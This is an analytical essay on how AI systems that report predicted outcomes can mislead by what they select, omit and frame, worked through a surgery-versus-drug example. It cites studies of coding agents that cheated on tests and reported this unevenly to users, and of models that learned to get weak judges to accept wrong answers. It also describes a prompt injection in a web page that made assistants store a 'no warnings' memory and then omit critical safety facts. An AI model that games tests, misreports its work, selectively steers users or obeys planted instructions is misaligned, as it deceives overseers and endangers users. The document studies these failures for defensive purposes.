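Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It can reveal things that the final answer leaves out. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied programming agents that cheated when a test conflicted with the written specification. In 454 of 467 cheating episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. The agents' reports to the user varied widely between models, so a person who read only the final report would sometimes not have known about the conflict.

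Cooney and colleagues also found that reading the reasoning was their best way to catch models with secrets. A second model that read it judged lies and honest answers correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% to 65% for the other detectors. But they had selected models whose reasoning mentioned the secret, which gave this method an advantage.

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs the intermediate steps to solve the problem. In other cases, the model continues to write out reasoning after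 its answer is already fixed.

*Position* (2026) describes another test, in which the tester changes the factor that the model gave as decisive. Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance of survival after surgery and gives the patient's age as the main reason. If the tester changes the age from 50 to 75 and the forecast falls as the reasoning implies, age did affect the forecast. But the forecast might also rise by five points whenever the prompt names a certain clinic, and the age test wouldn't reveal this. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports the same weakness in earlier tests, where models could appear faithful while leaving out important factors.

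Faithful reasoning can also lead to a false report. A human simulator might reason that the tumour is probably shrinking because the blood marker is normal and the patient feels well. It could then report a 5% chance of growth, and change that figure correctly whenever a tester changed the blood results. The reasoning would accurately describe how the reporter reached 5%, but it would omit the predictor's estimate of 85%.

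### Checking the probabilities

Calibration tests compare the probabilities in many reports with what happened. A language model can write a probability when someone asks how sure it is, and it also assigns a probability internally to each possible next word, such as "yes" or "no". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) stresses that these are different measurements.

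When a model writes its confidence as a number, the number tends to be too high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that these numbers mostly fall between 80% and 100% and are usually multiples of five. It also cites a gap between a model's internal probabilities and how confident its explanations make users feel. Models may be overconfident partly because some tests mark answers only as right or wrong, so a model scores better by guessing than by admitting doubt. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence without learning how often people are right when they express it.

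Developers can use past results to correct the probabilities a model writes. If events assigned a 90% probability happened 75% of the time, a program can replace 90% with 75%. This works as long as new questions resemble the old ones. Training the model on outcomes with a proper scoring rule can also help, although Turtel and colleagues found that some rules left much larger errors than others.

A model can be well calibrated without reporting everything it predicts. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) used a prompt that told models to always give a probability, and to fall back on the base rate, the general frequency of such events, if they couldn't answer. The base rate is an honest answer if the model knows nothing more, but a model that knows more could give the same answer, and a calibration test wouldn't show the difference.

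Suppose the predictor gives 100 patients a 90% chance of surviving surgery and another 100 a 70% chance, but the report lists 80% for all 200. The alternative, a drug, would give each of them a 75% chance, so they all choose surgery. If the predictor is right, 160 of the 200 survive, which is exactly 80%, so the report is perfectly calibrated. But about five more of the second hundred die than if they had seen the predictor's 70% and chosen the drug.

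The loss does lower the score under a proper scoring rule. Over the same 200 operations, the reported figures average 0.68 under the quadratic rule, and the predictor's own figures average 0.70. The hospital can make that comparison only if it already has the predictor's own figures. Otherwise it can check calibration separately for groups such as older patients or smokers, which would expose the false 80% if one of those groups happened to match the patients with a 70% chance.

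Calibration also depends on what the hospital counts as the outcome. If it scores forecasts by the blood marker, a system that predicts normal results for the patient with the hidden tumour will be right every time. The hospital would have to check the tumour itself, perhaps with a biopsy, to discover that the reported 5% was wrong.

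## Choosing which consequences to mention

Even a system that reports its predictions exactly has to choose which to report, because no patient could read them all. The hospital's survival-only message steered patients who took it at face value. Economists have proved that a sender can steer even a reader who reasons perfectly, so a patient who knew that the system favoured surgery, and allowed for it, could still be steered.

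### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Before hearing any evidence, the judge thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. She convicts if the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

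Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones:

```
share of cases that point to guilt = 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.60
chance of guilt in those cases     = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50
```

The judge now convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent. Her reasoning is correct, because each defendant she convicts has a 50% chance of being guilty. In 100 cases, she convicts 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times. She would have been right just as often if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone.

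The judge's possible final beliefs must average out to her initial belief, and here they do: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit correct reasoning puts on a sender who controls the information. In general, a sender can gain if there is something they would want the reader to know and a slight change in the reader's beliefs would not change the reader's choice. A slight change rarely matters to someone choosing from a short list, so a system that favours surgery can usually gain with patients who don't already intend to have it.

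Suppose surgery is right for 30 of every 100 patients with some condition, and patients agree to it only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right for them. A system with dozens of true comparisons to choose from might find an encouraging one for all 30 of these patients and for 30 of the other 70. If it gave the remaining 40 a discouraging one, 60 patients would have surgery. This would happen even if they all knew how the system chose and reasoned perfectly, because surgery is right for half of the patients who get an encouraging comparison.

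The prosecutor has to commit to a design and can't hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is a strong assumption, but they give examples that come close, such as a school that knows every student's marks and reports only broad grades. A trained AI also selects what to mention in the same way for everyone, but its users don't know how it selects, which makes them easier to steer than the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor could not gain more from any other way of communicating with a judge who reasons correctly, but this limit doesn't hold for a reader who fails to allow for the selection. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the same theory to measure how much language models gain by persuasion and how much information each of their messages reveals.

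Steering a user's choice may take very few facts. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) study two players who take turns choosing between two moves. One always guards against the worst result. The other can truthfully reveal some of their own future moves. If each player makes n choices, the second player needs at most n disclosures to bring about any outcome that disclosure can achieve. With 20 choices each, that is at most 20 true statements in a game that can unfold in about a trillion ways. The result is only an analogy for outcome reports, because these statements commit the player to future moves, and a system that only forecasts makes no such commitments.

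### What a reader can infer from silence

Other models of communication let the sender look at the facts before deciding what to say. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, most make one of two assumptions. In *cheap talk*, the sender can say anything, true or false, without penalty. In *verifiable disclosure*, the sender can withhold facts but can't lie about them.

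*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a sender in cheap talk reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and an adviser wants the patient to act as if it were 5 points higher than it is. Exact figures wouldn't work, because the patient would learn to subtract 5 points and the adviser would respond by adding more. But the adviser can credibly say whether the risk is below 13%, between 13% and 47%, or above 47%. When the risk is just under 13%, the adviser wants the patient to believe it is about 18%. The patient would infer about 7% from the lowest message and about 30% from the middle one, so exaggerating brings the patient no closer to 18%.

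If the adviser wanted to add 25 points or more, the patient could learn nothing from any message. In the extreme cases described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), an adviser who wants exactly what the patient wants can reveal everything, while messages from an adviser with directly opposed interests carry no information.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that when a sender can't lie, readers can treat silence as bad news. Suppose five clinics have complication rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and each can publish its audited rate or say nothing. The 5% clinic publishes so that patients don't mistake it for a worse one. Patients now expect a silent clinic to have a rate of 17.5%, the average of the other four, so the 10% clinic publishes too. For the same reason, the 15% and 20% clinics publish, and patients can conclude that the silent clinic is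 the worst. If patients could read an AI's reports this way, the AI would gain nothing by leaving out complication rates.

People don't draw this conclusion reliably. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld unless they got repeated feedback, which a patient who chooses an operation only once doesn't get.

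The inference also requires the reader to know what the sender could have disclosed. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, note that silence becomes ambiguous when evidence is expensive to check or not always available. Even a reader who spots an omission may draw the wrong conclusion from it. The study used language models as senders and receivers in settings such as insurance claims. In its illustration, a claim leaves out the patient's risk factors. The model screening the claim detects the gap but wrongly associates it with severe symptoms and rates the claim too favourably.

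If an operation has 500 consequences and an AI's forecast mentions 5, the patient can't assume that the other 495 were left out because they are bad news. Nearly all of them were left out to keep the forecast short. But if the system had a reason to hide one of them, the patient couldn't tell from the omission, because brevity would explain it equally well.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured how often AI assistants leave out something important when a user prefers brevity. The study gave five assistants questions about 100 everyday decisions, along with saved notes about the user. With the note "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers that left out a critical fact rose from 16% to 64%. For GPT-6 Luna, the least affected model, it rose from 4% to 12%. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything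 was missing. Nothing suggests that the assistants were trying to influence anyone's decision, so an omission alone is poor evidence of steering.

### Who decides what is relevant

A short report can't mention every consequence, so someone must decide which ones the user needs to know. Suppose surgery also leaves 10% of patients permanently hoarse, and the hospital doesn't count hoarseness as a complication. For a patient who counts hoarseness as a loss of 5 points, the risk lowers the value of surgery by half a point, and surgery still beats the drug by 73.5 to 69.2. For a singer who counts it as a loss of 60, the risk lowers the value of surgery by 6 points, and the drug wins by 69.2 to 68. Leaving hoarseness out of the report would therefore lead the singer to choose the wrong treatment.

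A rule like "mention anything that could change the choice" therefore depends on the user's values, even though it sounds neutral. If the system has no information about them, it has to use somebody else's. The hospital had already made this kind of judgement when it defined "complication".

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models grade the importance of facts from medical consultations. Two leading models hardly agreed, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models that followed a written rubric scored 0.66, although that test used different models and more facts. When an independent clinician applied the rubric, their grades were never more than one level away from the rubric-based grades. A rubric makes graders more consistent by fixing in advance what counts as important, but the singer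 may disagree with those priorities.

Alternatively, the AI can involve the user. One requirement in Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* is that the user can check a plan through a series of further questions. How many questions this takes depends on how well the AI understands people. In Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an AI at the lowest level doesn't know what people care about, so a user who tells it to cure cancer has to check every side effect, because the plan might remove the cancer and kill the patient.

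The AI can also model what the user believes and report where the user's expectations differ from its own. If a patient expects a 2% chance of complications from surgery and the AI predicts 15%, it would mention the 15%. Like advance ratings, this rule has the advantage of depending on what the patient believed before reading the report. But the most surprising consequence may be trivial, and the rule would leave out hoarseness for a singer who knew about the risk but forgot to consider it.

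A still more capable AI could notice when knowing something else might change the user's decision. Arbital recommends that the AI then warn the user rather than do what it thinks the user would have wanted. The user still makes the choice, but the AI selects its warnings by their likely effect on that choice. If it gave only the warnings that counted against the drug, it would be steering the user.

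Questions to the user can do harm too. In an example from Arbital, an AI has worked out what a much wiser version of the user would want. It tells the user that this version would stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, and asks whether that seems like a valid argument. Checking could harm the user. Ordinary questions can also influence a choice. Asking a patient "How would you feel if you never woke up from the anaesthetic?" is a way to learn about their values, but it also pushes them towards the drug. An AI that searched for the most effective questions would have the same problem as one that searched for the most effective reports.

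### Fixing the questions in advance

A hospital could choose which outcomes to report before anyone sees the predictions. Suppose there are 20 possible outcomes, and each is independently as likely to favour surgery as the drug. A system that looks at the predictions first has a 99.998% chance of finding two that favour surgery. If the hospital had picked two outcomes beforehand, the chance that both favoured surgery would be 25%.

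Medical research already has a rule like this, as major journals publish a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before they enrolled anyone. But Kamenica and Gentzkow use registration as an example of the commitment that makes persuasion possible. Their prosecutor also fixed the investigation in advance and reported everything it found. A fixed list stops a system from dropping an answer because of its content, but the people who write the list can still steer. A list that covered survival and left out complications would favour surgery for every patient.

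A fixed list also misses whatever its writers didn't foresee, such as a rare interaction with another medicine. The hospital could add "Is there anything else the patient should know?", but the system would then again be choosing what to mention, and its answer would be hard to check. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered information in medical notes, then tested whether eight designs of AI judge scored the flawed notes below the originals. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the researchers had added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when they had removed it. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text for the model to examine.

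Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, but a hospital with a fixed list of what a note should include can skip the harder half of the task, which is making that list.

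It also matters whether an assistant chooses the essential points before or after it considers its notes about the user. Cahyono tried two remedies on assistants whose notes described an anxious user who wanted brevity. The first was a one-line instruction never to leave out important information and to say when details were missing. With it, the assistants acknowledged most gaps but filled few of them, and Gemini's answers still lacked a critical fact 58% of the time, compared with 68% before. The second remedy had the assistant list one to three essential points before it took the notes into account. This restored more of the missing facts in four of the five models and made them less likely to pick an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. On questions that depended on the user's values, the rate at which DeepSeek V4 Pro did this fell from 60% to 15%.

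Another possible rule is to cover every action equally, so a report that gives the complication rate for the drug must also give it for surgery. This would prevent the most obvious imbalances, but the survival-only message already follows the rule, since it gives one figure for each treatment. The rule can also create a false balance. If surgery has thirty serious risks and the drug has three, listing three for each makes them look equally dangerous. Nor does the rule help with actions the report never mentions, such as waiting six months.

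### Letting the user explore

Users could instead choose what to look at. In notes posted online, Eli sketched a "planning oracle" that turns a request into a goal, generates up to millions of plans, and ranks them using a model of the user that predicts how much the user will like each one. The user can then explore how the top-ranked plans would play out, over days or decades, and ask for anything from a simple explanation to a textbook. The system also points out the consequences that would upset the user most.

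Exploration lets the singer ask about hoarseness without waiting for a designer to think of it. But patients can't ask about a consequence they have never heard of. If 3 of 500 consequences matter, a patient who looks at 10 at random has a 94% chance of missing all three. Real patients tend to look where they already expect a problem, rather than at random. Eli suggested that teams of people spend a very long time exploring each plan, which might be reasonable for a cure for cancer but not for one patient's operation. The system also still has to choose what to include in each answer.

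The system could fill some of these gaps by pointing out what the user would most object to. But this depends on its model of the user, and Eli saw that a plan could rank highly because the model was missing something the user cared about. The same omission would then stop the system from flagging the problem. If the model omits that the patient sings, the system would both recommend surgery and leave out the hoarseness.

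If the system ranks objections to surgery only by how upset the patient would be, it might start with a 1-in-10,000 chance of waking during the operation. Even if the patient counts waking as a loss of 100 points, that risk reduces the value of surgery by only 0.01 points, while the 15% chance of complications reduces it by 6. Multiplying each loss by its probability would correct the order, but the list would still leave out the benefits of surgery.

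Saved notes about a user can lead a system to leave out critical facts. In Cahyono's study, notes that described the user as anxious and bad with numbers made three of the five models do this more often, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Other people can also tamper with such notes. Cahyono put one line addressed to AI assistants into a web page and had the models summarise the page. Gemini and DeepSeek then always saved a note that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. With that note saved, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out something critical. Gemini told a user with an attached garage to put a generator "Under an eave or awning", without mentioning carbon monoxide.

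Users may also stop checking for rare serious mistakes when the AI is nearly always right, a danger Arbital calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency". If a hospital's system flagged everything important for 99 patients in a row, the hundredth patient would have little reason to look further.

### A second AI that looks for omissions

A second AI could do the checking. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, where a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser than in debates. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the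 adviser had obscured relevant evidence, which a rival would try to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no clear difference (51% to 49%). Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. A hospital that wants to use debate therefore has some reason to have patients or doctors, rather than a weaker model, judge the arguments.

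In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped AI judges in three of five pairings of models, on programming problems and logic puzzles. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. They also point out that earlier debates worked best when the judge couldn't see the source text, which suggests that part of the gain came from showing the judge evidence it didn't have. This is encouraging for outcome reports, because if a critic objects that a report leaves out complications, the hospital can ask the predictor for the two figures and add them.

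Deciding what to reward the critic for is harder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. But in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself properly. A critic with 150 words to cover 495 omitted consequences would also have to choose which ones to mention, just as the original report did.

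Each of these problems had a correct answer, but whether an omission matters depends on the patient. If the hospital rewards the critic for every omission, it will list trivial ones. If the hospital rewards it when the patient changes their mind, the critic will search for the most persuasive omissions and become a second system that steers. A safer reward would use values the patient stated before seeing any report. An omission could count, for example, only if its probability times the patient's stated loss exceeded 2 points. Hoarseness would count for the singer, at 6 points, but not for the patient who gives it half a point. The critic couldn't raise this score by frightening anyone, but it would miss any loss the patient hadn't thought to state.

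A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a fair selection of facts. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can prove a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

The hospital could also use two critics, one rewarded when the patient chooses surgery and the other when the patient chooses the drug. The first would bring up survival and the second would bring up complications, so together they would supply the full table. But neither would mention that the patient could safely wait six months, because neither is rewarded when the patient waits. To make sure patients hear about waiting, the hospital would have to put it on the fixed list of actions that every report covers.

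## Wording, numbers and layout

After a hospital decides which facts a report must contain, someone still has to word them and arrange them on a screen. "80% alive in five years" and "20% dead within five years" express the same fact, but people respond to them differently. A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently. A system that searches for the most effective report can use framing effects to steer a patient without lying or leaving anything out.

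### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In one, students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. Roughly half read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the rest read descriptions in terms of deaths.

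| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do | 22% |

The two rows describe the same programmes. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explained it with *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the size of a gain or loss in people's minds is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 / 3 = 8.2, so people would choose the sure option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, a sure loss of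 400 counts as 20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as 24.5 × 2/3 = 16.3, so people would choose the gamble.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports that researchers have replicated this result many times, and that a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger found a reliable effect whose size depends on the design of the task. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave four such problems to 198 students, who could open up to four cards with more information about the options before choosing. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, the gain and loss problems differed by 19 points. There was no clear difference among decisions made after opening more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and the gain and loss problems were about different topics, so the experiment can't show that reading more reduced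 the effect.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, tested a choice much closer to our patient's. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer* sets out figures of this kind in both wordings. Counted as survivors out of 100 patients, they are:

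| Still alive | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment itself | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

All three groups, including the doctors, found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying. *Puzzle*, a retelling on the website Statistics.com, reports that 84% of the doctors chose surgery after reading about a 90% survival rate in the first month, and 50% after reading about 10% mortality.

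This effect is hard to correct for because its direction varies. Positive wording made people avoid the gamble in the disease problem, but here it made them more willing to choose surgery, which might kill them within weeks. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) tries to explain this reversal. Later experiments mostly agree with McNeil and colleagues about surgery. Their pooled results show that people are about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than death.

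In the 1982 study, giving life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at set times also made surgery more attractive, as did naming the treatments.

### One set of figures in seven forms

An AI can correctly report the hospital's four figures in at least seven ways. The ranges in the last row assume that the surgery figures come from 100 past patients and the drug figures from 2,000.

| Form | Surgery | Drug |
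|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes | 80% alive in five years, 85% free of lasting complications | 70% alive, 98% free of complications |
| Bad outcomes | 20% dead, 15% with complications | 30% dead, 2% with complications |
| Counts | Of 100 patients, 80 live and 20 die; 15 have complications and 85 don't | 70 live and 30 die; 2 have complications and 98 don't |
| Absolute difference | 10 fewer deaths and 13 more complications per 100 | 10 more deaths and 13 fewer complications per 100 |
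| Relative difference | A third fewer deaths, 7.5 times as many complications | Half as many deaths again, 87% fewer complications |
| Words | Likely to be alive, unlikely to have complications | Likely to be alive, very unlikely to have complications |
| Ranges | 71–87% alive, 9–23% with complications | 68–72% alive, 1–3% with complications |

An *absolute* risk reduction is the difference between two risks, and a *relative* reduction is that difference divided by the original risk. If surgery lowers the risk of death from 30% to 20%, the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points and the relative reduction is one third. A fall from 3 in a million to 2 in a million is also a reduction of one third, so patients can't judge from a relative figure alone whether the risk is worth worrying about. In experiments, people prefer active treatments more often when they see relative reductions than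 when they see absolute ones.

A report can also mix relative and absolute figures. "Surgery cuts the risk of death by a third and adds 13 points to the risk of complications" makes surgery sound attractive. "Surgery adds 10 points to survival and multiplies complications by 7.5" makes it sound reckless. Both sentences are true and cover both outcomes. Requiring absolute figures throughout would prevent this.

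*Natural frequencies* are counts of people that keep each group in proportion to the whole. They help most when one probability depends on another. Suppose 15% of surgery patients will have complications, and a blood test flags 80% of those patients and 20% of the rest. A patient who tests positive might conclude that complications are 80% likely. In counts, out of 100 patients, the test flags 12 of the 15 who will have complications and 17 of the 85 who won't. So 12 of the 29 flagged patients, or 41%, will have complications. A report that uses counts can still favor one frame, though, by printing the number of survivors in large type and the number of deaths underneath.

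Even a correct account of what a treatment prevents can mislead. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of an imaginary vaccine that lowered the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. Similarly, "the drug removes every risk of the operation" is true, but it sounds better than "the drug avoids the operation's 2% complication rate."

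### Chances in words

The words in the table follow the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which "likely" means 66% to 100%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Survival is "likely" with either treatment, so the words hide surgery's 10-point advantage in survival but still show its disadvantage on complications. Although nobody designed the scale to favour the drug, a patient who read only the words would have little reason to choose surgery.

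*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that chatbots mostly express chances in words. It also found that language models rank these words in the same order as people do and place "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly. However, understanding the words is easier than choosing the right one for a forecast.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models put probabilities into words. Each model received 100 probabilities sampled from a simulated forecast, such as a patient's chance of having cancer. It then picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases a model never used.

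GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases were on average only 8 points from the values experts assign them. Most of the others did much worse, and all nine models tended to overstate how likely events were. No model scored above 0.40 on certainty. They kept choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the data. GPT-5.4's certainty score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by the spread of the forecast, so the low scores depend partly on how certainty is defined. Giving the models the correct summary numbers didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty lies in turning numbers into words.

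In an outcome report, ordinary code can print the predictor's number directly, so no language model needs to translate it. This matters most for frightened patients. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

### Ranges and a confident tone

A range shows how far a forecast might be off. In the table, surgery's survival rate could be as low as 71% and the drug's as high as 72%, so the evidence that surgery saves more lives is weaker than "80% against 70%" suggests. But some patients will avoid surgery because its range is wide, even though its best estimate is still 80%. Printing the ranges may therefore favour the drug for these patients, while leaving them out would favour surgery. Printing them is still better, because otherwise the patient can't know that surgery's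 figure comes from 100 people and the drug's from 2,000.

Chatbots more often convey certainty through tone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 304 people judged statements before and after reading an AI's response. The researchers made the responses hesitant, neutral or emphatic without changing their content, and separately varied how many facts and sources they included. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Emphatic responses also moved people towards the AI's view, but fewer people switched sides.

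On factual statements, where the AI was always right, the share of answers that agreed with it rose from 63% to 80%. On matters of opinion, where the AI took a side at random, the share rose from 50% to 65%, so people moved almost as far when there was no correct answer. In 19% of cases they moved away from the AI's position, partly because they had misread which side it was on. This was more common when the AI sounded unsure, so hedging can confuse readers as well as caution them.

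An AI's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking the doubtful parts of an answer. People who saw doubt marked on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) agreed with the AI more and were surer of their own answers than people who saw it marked on the relations the answer described.

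General warnings help less. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), notices about the risks of using chatbots for health questions lowered people's trust. Only people who already knew a lot became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. If a notice casts equal doubt on all four of the hospital's figures, the patient can't tell from it that the surgery figures are less reliable.

### Order, summaries and defaults

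Language models often change the tone of what they summarise. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise news interviews and product reviews, and classified each text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. The classifications differed in 26% of cases. In 10% of cases the summary drew noticeably more on the beginning of the text, so a summary of a review that opened with praise and ended with complaints could omit the complaints.

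In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, researchers then showed 70 people either original reviews or summaries. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had picked examples in which the tone changed drastically, so an average summary would have a smaller effect. Both the paper and the university describe the result as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms.

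Among other remedies, Alessa and colleagues tried to reduce changes in tone by making a model less likely to choose words with negative associations. This might restore balance to a summary that had become too negative. But in a report on surgery, it could also make the model avoid words such as "dead" and "complications", which could steer the user's choice.

A *default* is what happens if the user does nothing. If the hospital's screen says "Your operation is booked for Tuesday; press here to consider other treatments", a patient who is too tired or unsure to press will have surgery. A report can also have defaults, such as which treatment it opens on and which details stay hidden until someone asks. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) varied one of these defaults. It gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the US four decisions designed to trigger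 known biases. Some got no AI advice, some had to click for it, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that prompted them to reflect. The advice could reduce the biases, but its effect depended on the bias and on how the advice was designed.

### The user's own wording

Framing affects language models too, so the way a patient words a question can change the model's report. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. Each scenario gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure, for example a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure. The change of wording altered the recommendation in 32% of cases. Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when given the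 chance of success but advised against the action when given the chance of failure.

Chandramouli and Gernand found larger effects when models had to pick one of two options. Six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the problem was worded in terms of losses. Letting them read information cards first usually narrowed the gap, but GPT-4o-mini's was 66 points even after four cards. The narrowing is hard to interpret, because most of the cards gave extra reasons to choose the safe option.

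Leading questions have a similar influence. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) asked models differently framed questions about the same medical evidence. Their answers agreed less often about whether the evidence supported the treatment than when the questions had no slant, and the effect was no smaller in plain language than in technical language. A patient who hopes for surgery and words the question accordingly may therefore get a report that favors surgery, even from a system that was never rewarded for pleasing people.

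Zhang and colleagues found that stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the share of changed recommendations from 34% to 7% in the three models they tested. That 7% is about the same as the share that changed when a model answered one prompt twice. Telling the models to look past the framing reduced the share only to 23%. A hospital could go further and have its software turn every question into a standard query, so that the predictor never receives the patient's wording.

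### Fields that already try to inform

Medicine has decades of practice at describing outcomes without steering the choice. A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a choice, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them. Designers who follow the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) checklist use the same denominator and time period for every option, describe uncertainty, frame outcomes both positively and negatively, and present the options in equal detail.

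The latest Cochrane review of these aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They did not regret their decisions any more or less.

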